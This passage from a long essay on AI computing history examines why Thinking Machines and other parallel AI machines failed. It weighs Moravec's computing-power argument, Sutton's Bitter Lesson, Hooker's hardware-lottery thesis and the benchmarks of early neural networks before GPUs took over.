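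The CM-2 did impressive work on problems that split into many similar pieces, such as placing 15,000 components on a chip so that the wires between them were short. The standard method tries swapping pairs of components and keeps every swap that shortens the wires. To avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout, it also keeps some swaps that lengthen them, mainly early on. Tucker and Robertson put the time at 100 to 360 hours on a conventional computer and less than two hours on a full Connection Machine, which tried many swaps at once. Users also simulated crystals, searched for matching proteins and ran neural networks. Text retrieval, which had gone so badly for Salton, became a commercial service when Dow Jones used a Connection Machine to find articles in more than 175 publications in answer to questions typed in English. The service was useful, but it found relevant articles without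 understanding them.

The company's description of itself changed with its customers. In advertising from about 1986, it called itself "devoted to the application of parallel processing and artificial intelligence technologies". In a 1989 press release for the CM-2a, a smaller version of the CM-2, it left out AI and referred to "data-intensive computing applications encountered in business and science". Its example applications changed from understanding language and representing knowledge to designing drugs, simulating fluids and modelling how waves travel through rock, which interests oil companies. By then Hillis was less hopeful about commonsense reasoning, the problem the machine had been designed for, and he later said he had underestimated how hard it was.

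The CM-200, a later version of the CM-2, was three to five times faster, mainly because the engineers rewrote the system software to, in their words, "get the bit processors out of the way". This is strong evidence that the one-bit processors had come to hinder scientific work.

In 1990, Hillis still defended very large numbers of processors. Intel was selling parallel computers with an average of 32 commodity processors, the kind used in desktop computers. He told Garfinkel that Intel's approach would not last, because programmers who had learned to write for 100 processors would have to start again when a machine had 10,000. The CM-5, which Thinking Machines announced in autumn 1991, nevertheless used standard 32-bit processors. It also replaced the hypercube with a tree-shaped network, similar to one Resnikoff had proposed years earlier.

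### Why the money ran out

Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989, $700,000 on revenue of $45 million, and sales reached about $65 million in 1990. Handler responded by signing a ten-year lease on the company's offices at $6 million a year, or about $37 a square foot, when the software company Lotus was paying $8 almost across the street. The company also hired 120 more people.

Connection Machine sales depended on the government. In August 1991 the Wall Street Journal reported that DARPA had subsidised the sale of about 24 of the machines, sometimes paying the whole price. Taubes puts the subsidies at $55 million, about a fifth of everything Thinking Machines had earned up to then. Competitors protested, and the Bush administration ended the arrangement. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later confirmed the pattern in *High Performance Computing*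 (1993). It found that DARPA had helped place 24 machines from Thinking Machines and 44 from Intel, and that none of its major purchases had gone to the two companies' main rivals at the time.

Subsidies like these hid how few customers would have bought the machines with their own money. Gordon Bell, a computer designer, told the magazine *Upside* (1996) that the company had mistaken a few sales arranged by the government for a real market. DARPA's support also encouraged the company to build what its engineers found interesting. Lew Tucker, a research director who co-wrote the 1988 paper, told Taubes that their job was to build an interesting machine, not to work out whether it would make money.

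The subsidies stopped just as the company was changing products. Its staff had argued for eighteen months before settling on the CM-5's design. The standard chips chosen for it were not ready in time, so some machines went out with older, slower ones, and the CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when it was announced. Meanwhile Intel, MasPar and others were shipping faster computers. Thinking Machines lost $17 million in 1992, so the company was already in serious trouble when the CM-5 topped the first TOP500 list in June 1993.

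Software was a further obstacle. In 1988 Tucker and Robertson wrote that programmers adapted quickly and that most applications took less than a person-year. Five years later GAO concluded that software for massively parallel machines from every maker was still too primitive to make them useful. The two judgements are partly compatible, because the early applications were new programs written for the machine, often with the company's help, while GAO was concerned with languages, compilers and tools that any researcher could use.

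The company also missed chances to raise money elsewhere. Around 1990 several large computer firms wanted to merge with it or become partners, but Handler turned them down because she thought Thinking Machines could succeed alone with the machine that became the CM-5. American Express had bought two Connection Machines, and analysts expected businesses to want parallel computers for studying customers' buying habits. Hillis and Handler, who already resented having to sell to scientists, did not seriously pursue that market. A new president later did, but by then Sun and IBM, though interested in the company, would not take on its debts, which included $36 million in future rent. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994.

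Its market was disappearing as well. In 1990 Bell had bet Hillis that at the end of 1995 the fastest scientific computing would come from a machine with fewer than 100 processors, not one with more than 1,000. Bell claimed victory, but Hillis thought they had both lost because the market for supercomputers had almost vanished. The *Upside* article put the whole market for high-performance scientific and engineering computing at about $2 billion a year, less than half a percent of the $500 billion that Fortune had forecast for intelligent computers.

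Cray Computer's failure suggests that AI and massive parallelism don't fully explain Thinking Machines' bankruptcy. Seymour Cray, the most famous supercomputer designer, had founded the company in 1989 to build machines with a few extremely fast processors, the opposite of Hillis's approach. It spent more than $200 million and failed in spring 1995. The Los Angeles Times (1995) blamed the machine's price, cheap alternatives and a Pentagon that no longer wanted experimental supercomputers.

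## The view that there was too little computing power

In 1976 Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford University, was trying to make a computer see. His laboratory's PDP-10 needed at least ten seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average from every point, to a picture of 256 by 256 points. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the human visual system does ten billion of these single-point operations a second, 1.6 million times as many as the PDP-10. He thought a clever program could skip some of the work, but that matching human vision would still take about 100,000 PDP-10s.

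He thought this gap distorted AI research. Researchers without enough computing power have to look for clever shortcuts that may not exist, and he compared them to people trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", so even a bad aeroplane with a strong engine gets off the ground, and its builders can then improve it.

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more power, and thought that existing computers might be enough if people programmed them well. He also proposed a test, based on the fact that a slow computer can do what a fast one does if it has enough time and memory. By Moravec's own figures,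 a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, nearly two days, to process one large picture fully, and a newer model about nine hours. If only speed was missing, Moravec should have been able to leave the program running and show the result.

This is a good objection for a single picture, but a weaker one for larger tasks. By Moravec's later estimate of the brain's power, a computer of that era would have needed about three years to do what a brain does in one second, and a researcher has to run a program many times to get it right.

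### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

More than twenty years later, Moravec added a historical argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). AI researchers bought cheaper computers instead of more powerful ones, because budgets shrank while the number of research groups grew.

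| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Approximate price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

By 1990 researchers had no reason to buy cheaper computers, so better chips finally made their programs faster. The computing power available to each AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years computers began to read printed text and recognise speech, and robots drove long distances across the United States.

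Moravec also matched computing power to what robots could see. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS a complicated grey patch, and at 100 MIPS a road. The methods changed too. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, good text-reading programs used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared above 100 MIPS. If this pattern is general, a shortage of computing power can look like a shortage of ideas, because people don't develop methods that their computers are too slow to run.

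In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, a government could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it was the best computer any AI researcher had, the 1 MIPS figure was irrelevant, since some had used Connection Machines before 1990.

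Moravec replied that during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992 he had tried about six ways of running his robot-mapping program on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors, a sixteenth of a full machine. The program had to repeatedly line up two grids in different positions, and communication between processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He said other users had found the same, and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. His account supports the view that AI programs lacked computing power even where a parallel machine was available, though the cause in this case was a poor fit between program and hardware.

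Japan's Parallel Inference Machines are a harder case for Moravec. The largest had a peak speed equivalent to at least 10,000 MIPS, thousands of times what a typical AI program had in the 1980s. Wlodzislaw Duch, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, said that the project had advertised its inference speeds and "not much came out of it". Moravec answered that the AI community still underestimated scale, since a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a human's, while AI's computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. That is a fair reply about human-level intelligence, but it doesn't explain why a ten-thousandfold increase brought so little when, on his account, a hundredfold increase had taken robots from following white lines to following roads.

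Moravec worked out what firing most researchers would achieve, though he did not endorse it. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The researchers then have enough power in year 20. If ten of them share the whole computer budget, each has 100 times as much power and reaches the threshold in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He also granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers. So he was claiming only that computing power was the main limit at the rate it was then growing, which is a narrower claim than his slogan about flying.

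### The retina and the brain

The figure of 100 million MIPS comes from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did something similar. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the calculation is:

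1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times larger. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, matching it takes about 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

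A full CM-1 was rated at roughly 1,000 MIPS, so on Moravec's scale it had the power of about one retina.

The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of the estimate. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his figure grew. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits, and got 1 million MIPS. In the 1980s he scaled up the retina by number of neurons and got 10 million. He then scaled by volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 100 million. Anders Sandberg, another commentator on the 1998 paper, objected that the retina is unusually specialised and regular tissue. He made a rough estimate of 10 billion MIPS, based on signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex. Moravec thought the retina might be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain, so his estimate could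 be too high or too low.

A later estimate falls inside this range. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. That is ten times Moravec's last figure, if one instruction counts as one FLOP.

These estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but even the lowest is about a thousand times the CM-1's computing power. If intelligence needs anything like a brain's worth of computing, none of these machines could have run it at human speed. Intelligence may need less, however. *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), also by Moravec, allows that computers of the time might plausibly be fast enough for reasoning, but calls the idea "preposterous for sensing".

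### Chess

Chess offers a cleaner test, because it has a standard measure of skill, the Elo rating, and because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines while the rest of AI worked with 1 MIPS. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times more computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, enough to score about 80 percent against the weaker program. Computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the ratings. But programming methods improved over the same period, so they may account for some of that 88 percent.

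Massively parallel machines also did well at chess. Kuszmaul, a researcher at MIT, ran a program called StarTech on a 512-processor CM-5, and it tied for third place at the 1993 ACM International Computer Chess Championship.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated it at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his retina-based estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the match as support for that estimate.

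Later programs undermined that comparison. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a strong modern program, played thousands of games while searching fewer and fewer positions. It still played at Kasparov's level with the power of a 68-MIPS computer, and a 1994 desktop chip could reach 70 MIPS. By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov would have been using about one part in 1.5 million of his brain. The paper estimates that better programming cut the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 compared with older programs on ordinary computers. Chess therefore supports the claim that more power brings steady progress, but it is weak evidence of how much power a task needs, because that depends on the program.

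Chess also benefits unusually from raw computing power. Its rules are simple enough that a program can generate every legal move, every reply and so on without knowing anything about the world. If each player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. A faster computer can look further ahead and play better with no other change. A program that translates Russian has no such list of legal moves, and looking further ahead would not help it translate a word missing from its dictionary.

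Hanson raised the related problem that many AI researchers had avoided the fields Moravec used as examples (chess, vision, speech and handwriting) because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much knowledge a program had. We can learn little about the second kind of problem from progress that follows hardware in the first. Moravec replied that those researchers had made a "giant mistake" in thinking they could get intelligence by copying conscious reasoning. He said most human skill is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up collecting that knowledge. Moravec answered only that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", and agreed that future systems would need much more data gathering.

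### "The Bitter Lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known modern version of the argument. It says that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have worked best by a large margin. Sutton argues that a researcher's computing power hardly changes over a few years, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the subject. Over a longer period computing becomes far cheaper, and programs that can use the extra power overtake those that rely on human knowledge. Sutton named search and learning as two kinds of method that can keep using more power.

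Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives four examples of general methods that used more computing power and beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, deep search beat programs built on human understanding of the game. Search did the same in Go twenty years later, helped by learning from self-play. In a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed rules for finding edges and shapes. Sutton chose all four after they had succeeded, and the essay doesn't count the general methods that received a great deal of computing power and still failed. The Fifth Generation project might be one such failure, since it greatly sped up proof search, which is a general method.

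Sutton's argument, unlike Moravec's, implies that the parallel machines failed partly because their main AI programs could not use extra computing power to become more capable. Extra processors made the programs Hillis had in mind answer sooner, but did not add to the facts that people had typed in. On this reading, a faster Connection Machine would have had the same trouble.

Sutton has since rejected the idea that scale is enough. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said "You need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. He called large language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they use enormous computing power but learn from text that people wrote, which he said will run out. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he had said he expected systems that learn from their own experience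 to overtake language models. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of the essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. Sutton's later remarks fit the soft reading.

The New Savanna blog post *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes a stronger version of this view from Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher who thinks Moravec's 1976 essay has been proved right. Albanie had spent months designing specialised neural networks at Oxford before a simpler system trained with far more computing power beat them in 2021. The blogger replies that computing power is necessary but not sufficient.

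### How much more power neural networks needed

The most direct evidence comes from people who tried to train neural networks on parallel computers at the time. Jeff Dean, later the head of AI at Google, wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on two ways of splitting backpropagation among processors. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) recalled being convinced that training a network on 64 processors instead of one would let the network solve more interesting problems. He wrote that the field needed "about one million times more computational power, not sixty-four times", and that computers became that powerful in about 2008.

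Hillis reached a similar view of his own machine, the Connection Machine. In a 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, he said people had used it for neural networks but it was thousands of times too slow, and he had been "off by a factor of a thousand, maybe a million". He also said he had originally built it for neural networks, but his 1981 memo and his thesis were mainly about semantic networks, so this part of his account is partly hindsight.

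Dean's and Hillis's figures are recollections, not experimental results, but they are still more useful than the brain estimates for judging neural networks because they are based on methods that later worked. Dean had also chosen the right method, so it is hard to argue that only ideas were missing in his case.

Dean credits Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, for the millionfold increase. But a millionfold increase in 18 years requires doubling every 11 months. Computers that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become only about 4,000 times faster by 2008. Some of the remainder came from graphics processors, which were designed to draw images but also suited neural networks. Dean cites a 2008 result in which a graphics processor ran certain learning programs up to 72.6 times faster than the best version for a conventional processor.

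## The view that hardware and software did not fit the methods that later worked

If chip design can matter as much as it did for Dean's graphics processor, the early parallel machines may have had enough hardware to make neural networks useful years sooner, but in the wrong form. Hooker, a researcher at Google when her essay appeared, argues that such mismatches delayed the field by decades.

### Hooker's argument

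Hooker begins by noting that most of the parts of a modern neural network existed by the end of the 1980s, but deep neural networks, those with many layers, took about three decades to win wide acceptance. She dates backpropagation to 1963, with rediscoveries in 1976 and 1988. She dates convolutional networks, which scan an image by applying the same small set of weights at every position, to 1982. By 1989, researchers had combined the two.

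Hooker blames the delay largely on the central processing unit (CPU). Running a network means multiplying large tables of weights by lists of signals. The CPU does very little with each weight but has to fetch every one from memory through the von Neumann bottleneck. She concludes that training used up the available memory bandwidth, so nobody could train networks with many layers on CPUs.

In her account, most alternatives to the CPU favoured Lisp and Prolog and handled neural networks poorly. Her examples are the Connection Machine, SPACE, the Fifth Generation machines and the Ring Array Processor from Berkeley. A few chips did suit neural networks, including an analogue one from 1991, but they soon disappeared because custom chips were expensive to revise and there was no consumer market to cover the cost.

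In the 2000s researchers began training networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips sold mainly for video games. Drawing a scene and multiplying tables of weights both involve doing the same simple arithmetic on huge numbers of values. Hooker calls this a fluke. To show the gain, she compares a 2012 Google network that learned to pick out cats using 16,000 CPU cores with a system that did the same task a year later using, by her count, two CPU cores and four GPUs.

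Hooker also thinks symbolic AI stayed popular partly because it fitted the software tools so well. Lisp and Prolog dominated AI until the mid-1990s, and universities expected AI students to master at least one of them. Both were poorly suited to neural networks, so most neural network researchers wrote their programs in lower-level languages such as C++. Matlab, a language for numerical work, gained a neural network toolbox in 1992, and dedicated libraries such as Torch became available only around 2002.

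Researchers' beliefs about the right method may also have shaped their choice of tools. AI researchers used Lisp because they already thought intelligence consisted of manipulating symbols, and Hillis chose Lisp for the Connection Machine because those researchers were his intended customers. These tools may then have made it harder to try other methods.

### Neural networks on the parallel machines

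Researchers did run neural networks on these computers and published the speeds. The usual test was NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce written English. It has 203 input units, 60 hidden units and 26 output units, and the version that most groups timed has 13,826 weights.

The Connection Machine was designed for semantic networks, but within about a year of its launch, in 1987, Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg implemented backpropagation on it. Their paper, *Network learning on the connection machine*, reports that the machine could handle networks of up to 16 million links at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2, one of the fastest conventional supercomputers. Brown's *Neural Network Implementation Approaches for the Connection Machine*, from the same year, found that SIMD control allowed simple programs for neural networks.

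The Cray was a weak comparison, however. *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* (Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues, 1988) describes training NETtalk on Warp, a $350,000 machine from Carnegie Mellon University with ten floating-point processors. Warp processed 17 million connections a second. The CM-1 managed 2.6 million with 16,384 processors, and an estimated 13 million with all 65,536 on a larger network.

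The CM-1 lost because of how the program used it. Blelloch and Rosenberg gave each weight its own processor, so signals had to travel between processors at every step, and they found that this communication slowed the program more than the arithmetic did. NETtalk also has fewer than 16,384 weights, so three-quarters of a full machine would have been idle.

Warp's programmers divided the training examples, rather than the network, among its processors. Nine processors each worked on ten examples at once while the weights streamed past, and the tenth added up the corrections. Each weight read from memory served 90 examples. This arrangement avoids most of the bottleneck that Hooker describes, and depends on the program as much as on the chip. A CM-1 processor could not have done the same, because its 4,096 bits of memory hold only 128 32-bit numbers, and NETtalk has 203 input signals. The mismatch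 that Hooker describes was therefore real for the CM-1, but it came from limits on memory and on messages between processors, and had little to do with Lisp.

The Carnegie Mellon group also used Warp to train a network of 105,084 weights to find the road in camera images for a self-driving van. Training took about three and a half hours and went through about 50,000 simulated pictures 40 times.

A better program also helped the Connection Machine. *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, by Zhang, Mckenna, Waltz and colleagues at Thinking Machines, describes a program that gave each processor one unit from every layer and the weights leading into it. Each processor multiplied the signal it held by the matching weight, added the product to a running total and passed the signal to its neighbour. The processors repeated this once for each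 unit in the layer, which completed every total. Communication now took only about a third of the running time. The group measured 2.5 million weight updates a second on 4,096 processors and calculated 40 million for a full machine. The calculation is plausible because the parts of the machine that worked on separate examples hardly needed to communicate.

IBM's GF11, an experimental SIMD computer with 566 processors, was far faster. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, reported 901 million connections a second using the 356 processors that worked at the time. Witbrock had been using a Convex C-1, a small supercomputer, to train networks to recognise spoken digits, and a typical run took about a week. He and Zagha thought transcribing ordinary speech would need a simulator several orders of magnitude faster.

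The published speeds measure different things, as the table shows.

| Machine | Processors | Millions per second | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge 32 minicomputer | 1 | 0.05 | Training NETtalk |
| Cray-2 | up to 4 | 7 | Training |
| CM-1 | 16,384 | 2.6 | Training NETtalk, after loading |
| CM-1 | 65,536 | 13 | Training a larger network, estimated |
| Warp | 10 | 17 | Training NETtalk, including reading in the examples |
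| CM-2 | 65,536 | 40 | Training, scaled up from 2.5 on 4,096 processors |
| CM-2 | 65,536 | 180 | Forward pass only, calculated from the 40 |
| GF11 | 356 | 901 | Training NETtalk, one change of weights per pass, loading excluded |
| GF11 | 512 | about 180 | Training with frequent changes of weights, estimated |
| Ring Array Processor | up to 40 | 106 | Training, weights changed after every example |
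| CNAPS, eight chips | 512 | 2,379 | Training, simulated, 16-bit whole-number weights |

Even these papers mixed the measures. Zhang and colleagues listed the CM-2 at 180 million and Warp at 17 million, an apparent tenfold lead. But the CM-2 figure covers only the forward pass, in which the network produces an answer, while the Warp figure covers training. On training alone, the CM-2 led by 40 million to 17 million, using 65,536 one-bit processors and their floating-point chips against Warp's ten processors.

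Learning speed also depends on how often a program changes the weights. The GF11 program added up the corrections from all 12,022 training examples before changing anything. At 901 million connections a second, a pass through the examples took about 0.18 seconds. A machine running at 106 million would take 1.6 seconds per pass. Ten passes were enough to learn NETtalk when the weights changed after every example, so the slower machine would need 16 seconds. In that time it would make about 120,000 small corrections, while the GF11 would make 85 large ones. Witbrock and Zagha wrote that the GF11 might conceivably take longer to learn NETtalk than slower machines. In speech recognition, however, they had found that pooled corrections sometimes worked better.

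They also mention a CM-2 program by Alexander Singer, which they estimated ran at 400 to 650 million connections a second. The estimate is rough because Singer used a different measure, but it is at least ten times the speed that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same hardware. Anyone judging the CM-2 by its early neural network programs would have badly underrated it. Some of the apparent unsuitability of hardware in this record came from a shortage of people who had worked out how to program it.

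### Machines built for neural networks

The Ring Array Processor was designed for neural networks, not for logic programming as Hooker lists it, and this mistake affects her argument. The paper she cites, *The Ring Array Processor (RAP)* by Morgan, Beck and colleagues (1992), describes it in the subtitle as a peripheral for "connectionist applications", meaning neural networks. In *The RAP* (1990), Morgan, Beck and colleagues had described it as a machine for layered neural networks, aimed at recognising continuous speech. Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues write in *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor* that they built it "with ANN [artificial neural network] algorithms in mind" and programmed it in C++, C and assembler.

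The machine was modest, built from boards with four commercial signal-processing chips each. The processors were connected in a ring and each passed data to the next, so none needed a full copy of the weights. With up to 40 processors, the machine processed 574 million connections a second in the forward pass and updated 106 million a second in training. The group used it every day, for studies that would have taken more than a century on a workstation of the time.

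With the list corrected, the RAP is an example of a computer that suited neural networks, existed by 1990 and still did not change AI. This is evidence that a mismatch in design was not the whole explanation. The RAP's history fits better with Hooker's other point, that specialised machines had too few users to survive, and with the view that every machine of the period was too slow.

The RAP's builders wrote CLONES, a C++ library in which a researcher assembled a network from ready-made layers and connections and trained it with a standard procedure. Modern neural network libraries work in much the same way, so the idea existed about ten years before Torch. But few people had the computer it ran efficiently on. The GF11 group wrote its simulator in a proprietary IBM language and fitted the instructions to the hardware by hand. Its first attempts usually reached less than half the best possible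 speed. Warp had its own language. Hooker is right that the lack of shared software kept these efforts separate, since each group had to solve the same problems again.

According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog by computer designers, neural network chips attracted much interest in the late 1980s and 1990s for uses including translation, speech, image recognition and self-driving cars. The fastest design in the table is CNAPS, from the Oregon company Adaptive Solutions. Each chip had 64 simple processors under SIMD control. To save silicon, the engineers stored weights as 16-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, and found this accurate enough for training. McCartor, in *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip*, gives 2.38 billion weight updates a second for eight chips on one board. That figure came from a simulator that reproduced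 the chip's timing at each clock cycle, before anyone had measured a real board.

In the company's slides, *CNAPS*, Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991) claim that a single chip trained NETtalk in six seconds, using 76,700 presentations of training examples. The Ridge 32, on which NETtalk first ran, took 0.275 seconds per presentation, so it would have needed nearly six hours. The chip's figures come from its vendor, but even a tenth of that speed would have been a large gain for a small network.

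On-chip memory limited the size of the network. A CNAPS chip held 128K 16-bit weights, so eight chips held about a million, and McCartor's test network of 956,000 weights nearly filled them. A larger network needed more chips or slower transfers from outside memory.

### Why commodity processors won

Bell (1992) argued in *Ultracomputers* that a machine can suit its task and still be a bad purchase. He was writing about the race to build a computer with a peak speed of a teraflop, or a trillion operations a second. Intel was offering a 1.8-teraflop machine for $300 million, or about 6,000 FLOP/s per dollar. Bell expected computers in 1995 to provide 25,000 FLOP/s per dollar, which would cut the price of a teraflop from about $170 million to $40 million or less. He called buying one early "foolish" and wanted the government to spend the money on training and software instead.

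Bell's forecast rested on the commodity microprocessor, which he expected to improve by 60 percent a year, or about fourfold every three years. Clock speeds were rising only about 25 percent a year, and the rest of the improvement came from adding transistors and using them to do more at once. The large processors in traditional supercomputers improved more slowly and gave 500 to 1,000 FLOP/s per dollar, against 5,000 for the chips in a good workstation. Bell was about a year too optimistic about when a computer would first pass a teraflop. Intel's ASCI Red, built from ordinary Pentium Pro processors, did so in December 1996.

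Custom chips had short lives because commodity processors improved so quickly. Suppose a company spends three years designing a neural network chip ten times faster than today's commodity processor. By the time it is finished, commodity processors are four times faster, so the advantage has shrunk to about 2.4. Less than two years later the advantage is gone, and to stay ahead the company must already have paid for a second design. Bell gave a real example. He expected the microprocessors of 1995 to be 12 to 25 times faster than the vector chips in the CM-5, which Thinking Machines had announced less than a year before he wrote.

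Commodity chips could improve this quickly because millions of customers shared the cost of designing them. Better chips brought more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, call the universality of computer chips "a triumph of technology and of economics". A chip for neural networks had no such buyers in 1991, because neural networks could not yet do much that the public would pay for. They would have needed faster hardware to become useful enough to attract those buyers.

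Software added to the problem. Bell pointed out that finding a good parallel method and writing the program took a long time, while processors went out of date every three years. A program for a commodity processor could move to its successor, but one tailored to a custom machine often could not be used once that machine was obsolete.

Bell also reported that the industry had dropped the SIMD approach of the CM-2. Such a machine ran one large job at a time, suited only a few very large problems and was almost useless for ordinary sequential work, so it was uneconomic for a computing centre. These are reasons to avoid SIMD as the design of a whole computer, but they apply much less to a cheap SIMD chip that sits beside an ordinary processor and handles only the parallel work.

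### From graphics to neural networks

The GPU was that kind of chip. In a personal computer, the CPU ran the operating system and the game's logic, while the GPU did the repetitive arithmetic needed to draw the picture. Groups of its processors used SIMD, much as the Connection Machine's did, but people who wanted better-looking games paid for its development. Each new generation reached millions of homes regardless of demand from scientists.

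Hooker cites attempts to run neural networks on GPUs from 2004 onwards, including one in 2006 for reading documents. GPUs were awkward to program at first because they accepted only graphics commands. A researcher had to store the weights as the colours of an image, write the multiplication as a program for shading pixels, and read the answer from the resulting picture.

GPUs were not obviously better hardware either. A 2004 study by Kayvon Fatahalian and colleagues at Stanford University, which Hooker also cites, found that even a nearly ideal program for multiplying tables of numbers ran less efficiently on GPUs than on the CPUs of the day. The GPUs could do more arithmetic but could not fetch numbers fast enough to use that capacity. Hooker criticizes CPUs for the same kind of memory limit.

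In 2007 the GPU maker Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for programming its chips in a version of the C language. A programmer wrote one function, and the GPU ran thousands of copies of it on different data. Nvidia also supplied libraries for common calculations, including matrix multiplication. Researchers no longer had to know anything about graphics to use a GPU, and a program written for one Nvidia chip would generally run faster on the next. Earlier parallel machines also had good programming languages, such as CM Fortran, but none of these ran on a card that a student could buy in a shop.

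In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used GPUs to train a network with several layers that read handwritten digits more accurately than earlier programs. Their method was essentially the backpropagation of the 1980s, run for much longer on a larger network. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a convolutional network with about 60 million weights on two gaming GPUs in five to six days. The network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and many computer vision researchers then switched to neural networks.

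People who worked on the hardware tend to give it most of the credit. In MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that hardware had "enabled" the deep learning revolution, since many of the algorithms dated from the 1980s. Nvidia sells the chips, but even Dally counted large sets of labelled data among the causes. Yann LeCun, who trained some of the first convolutional networks, is a better source. He wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the available hardware and software had "greatly influenced" progress in neural networks. According to a reader's summary of the paper, he credited their revival to the combination of improved methods, larger datasets, cheap computing on GPUs and open-source software.

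Hooker's word "fluke" fits the origin of the GPU better than the discovery that it suited neural networks. Nobody designed the early chips for neural networks, but several groups independently tried them within a few years because they were looking for cheap arithmetic and GPUs had a lot of it. Her example of Google's cat network also shows that large networks could learn on CPUs, given 16,000 cores. Without GPUs, neural networks would probably have succeeded later and at much greater cost, in the few organisations that could afford them. If so, the hardware lottery determined when neural networks succeeded and who could work on them, but it is less clear that it determined whether they would succeed.

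Hooker admits that there is little evidence on whether new hardware could open up new lines of research, because it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Her account of the 1980s and 1990s is hard to test for the same reason. The RAP comes closest to a test, because it suited neural networks and researchers used it for years. But the largest version its builders reported testing had 40 processors, and the machine never had a mass market, so it cannot show what a cheap, widely sold chip of the same kind would have done in 1990.

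## The view that data was missing

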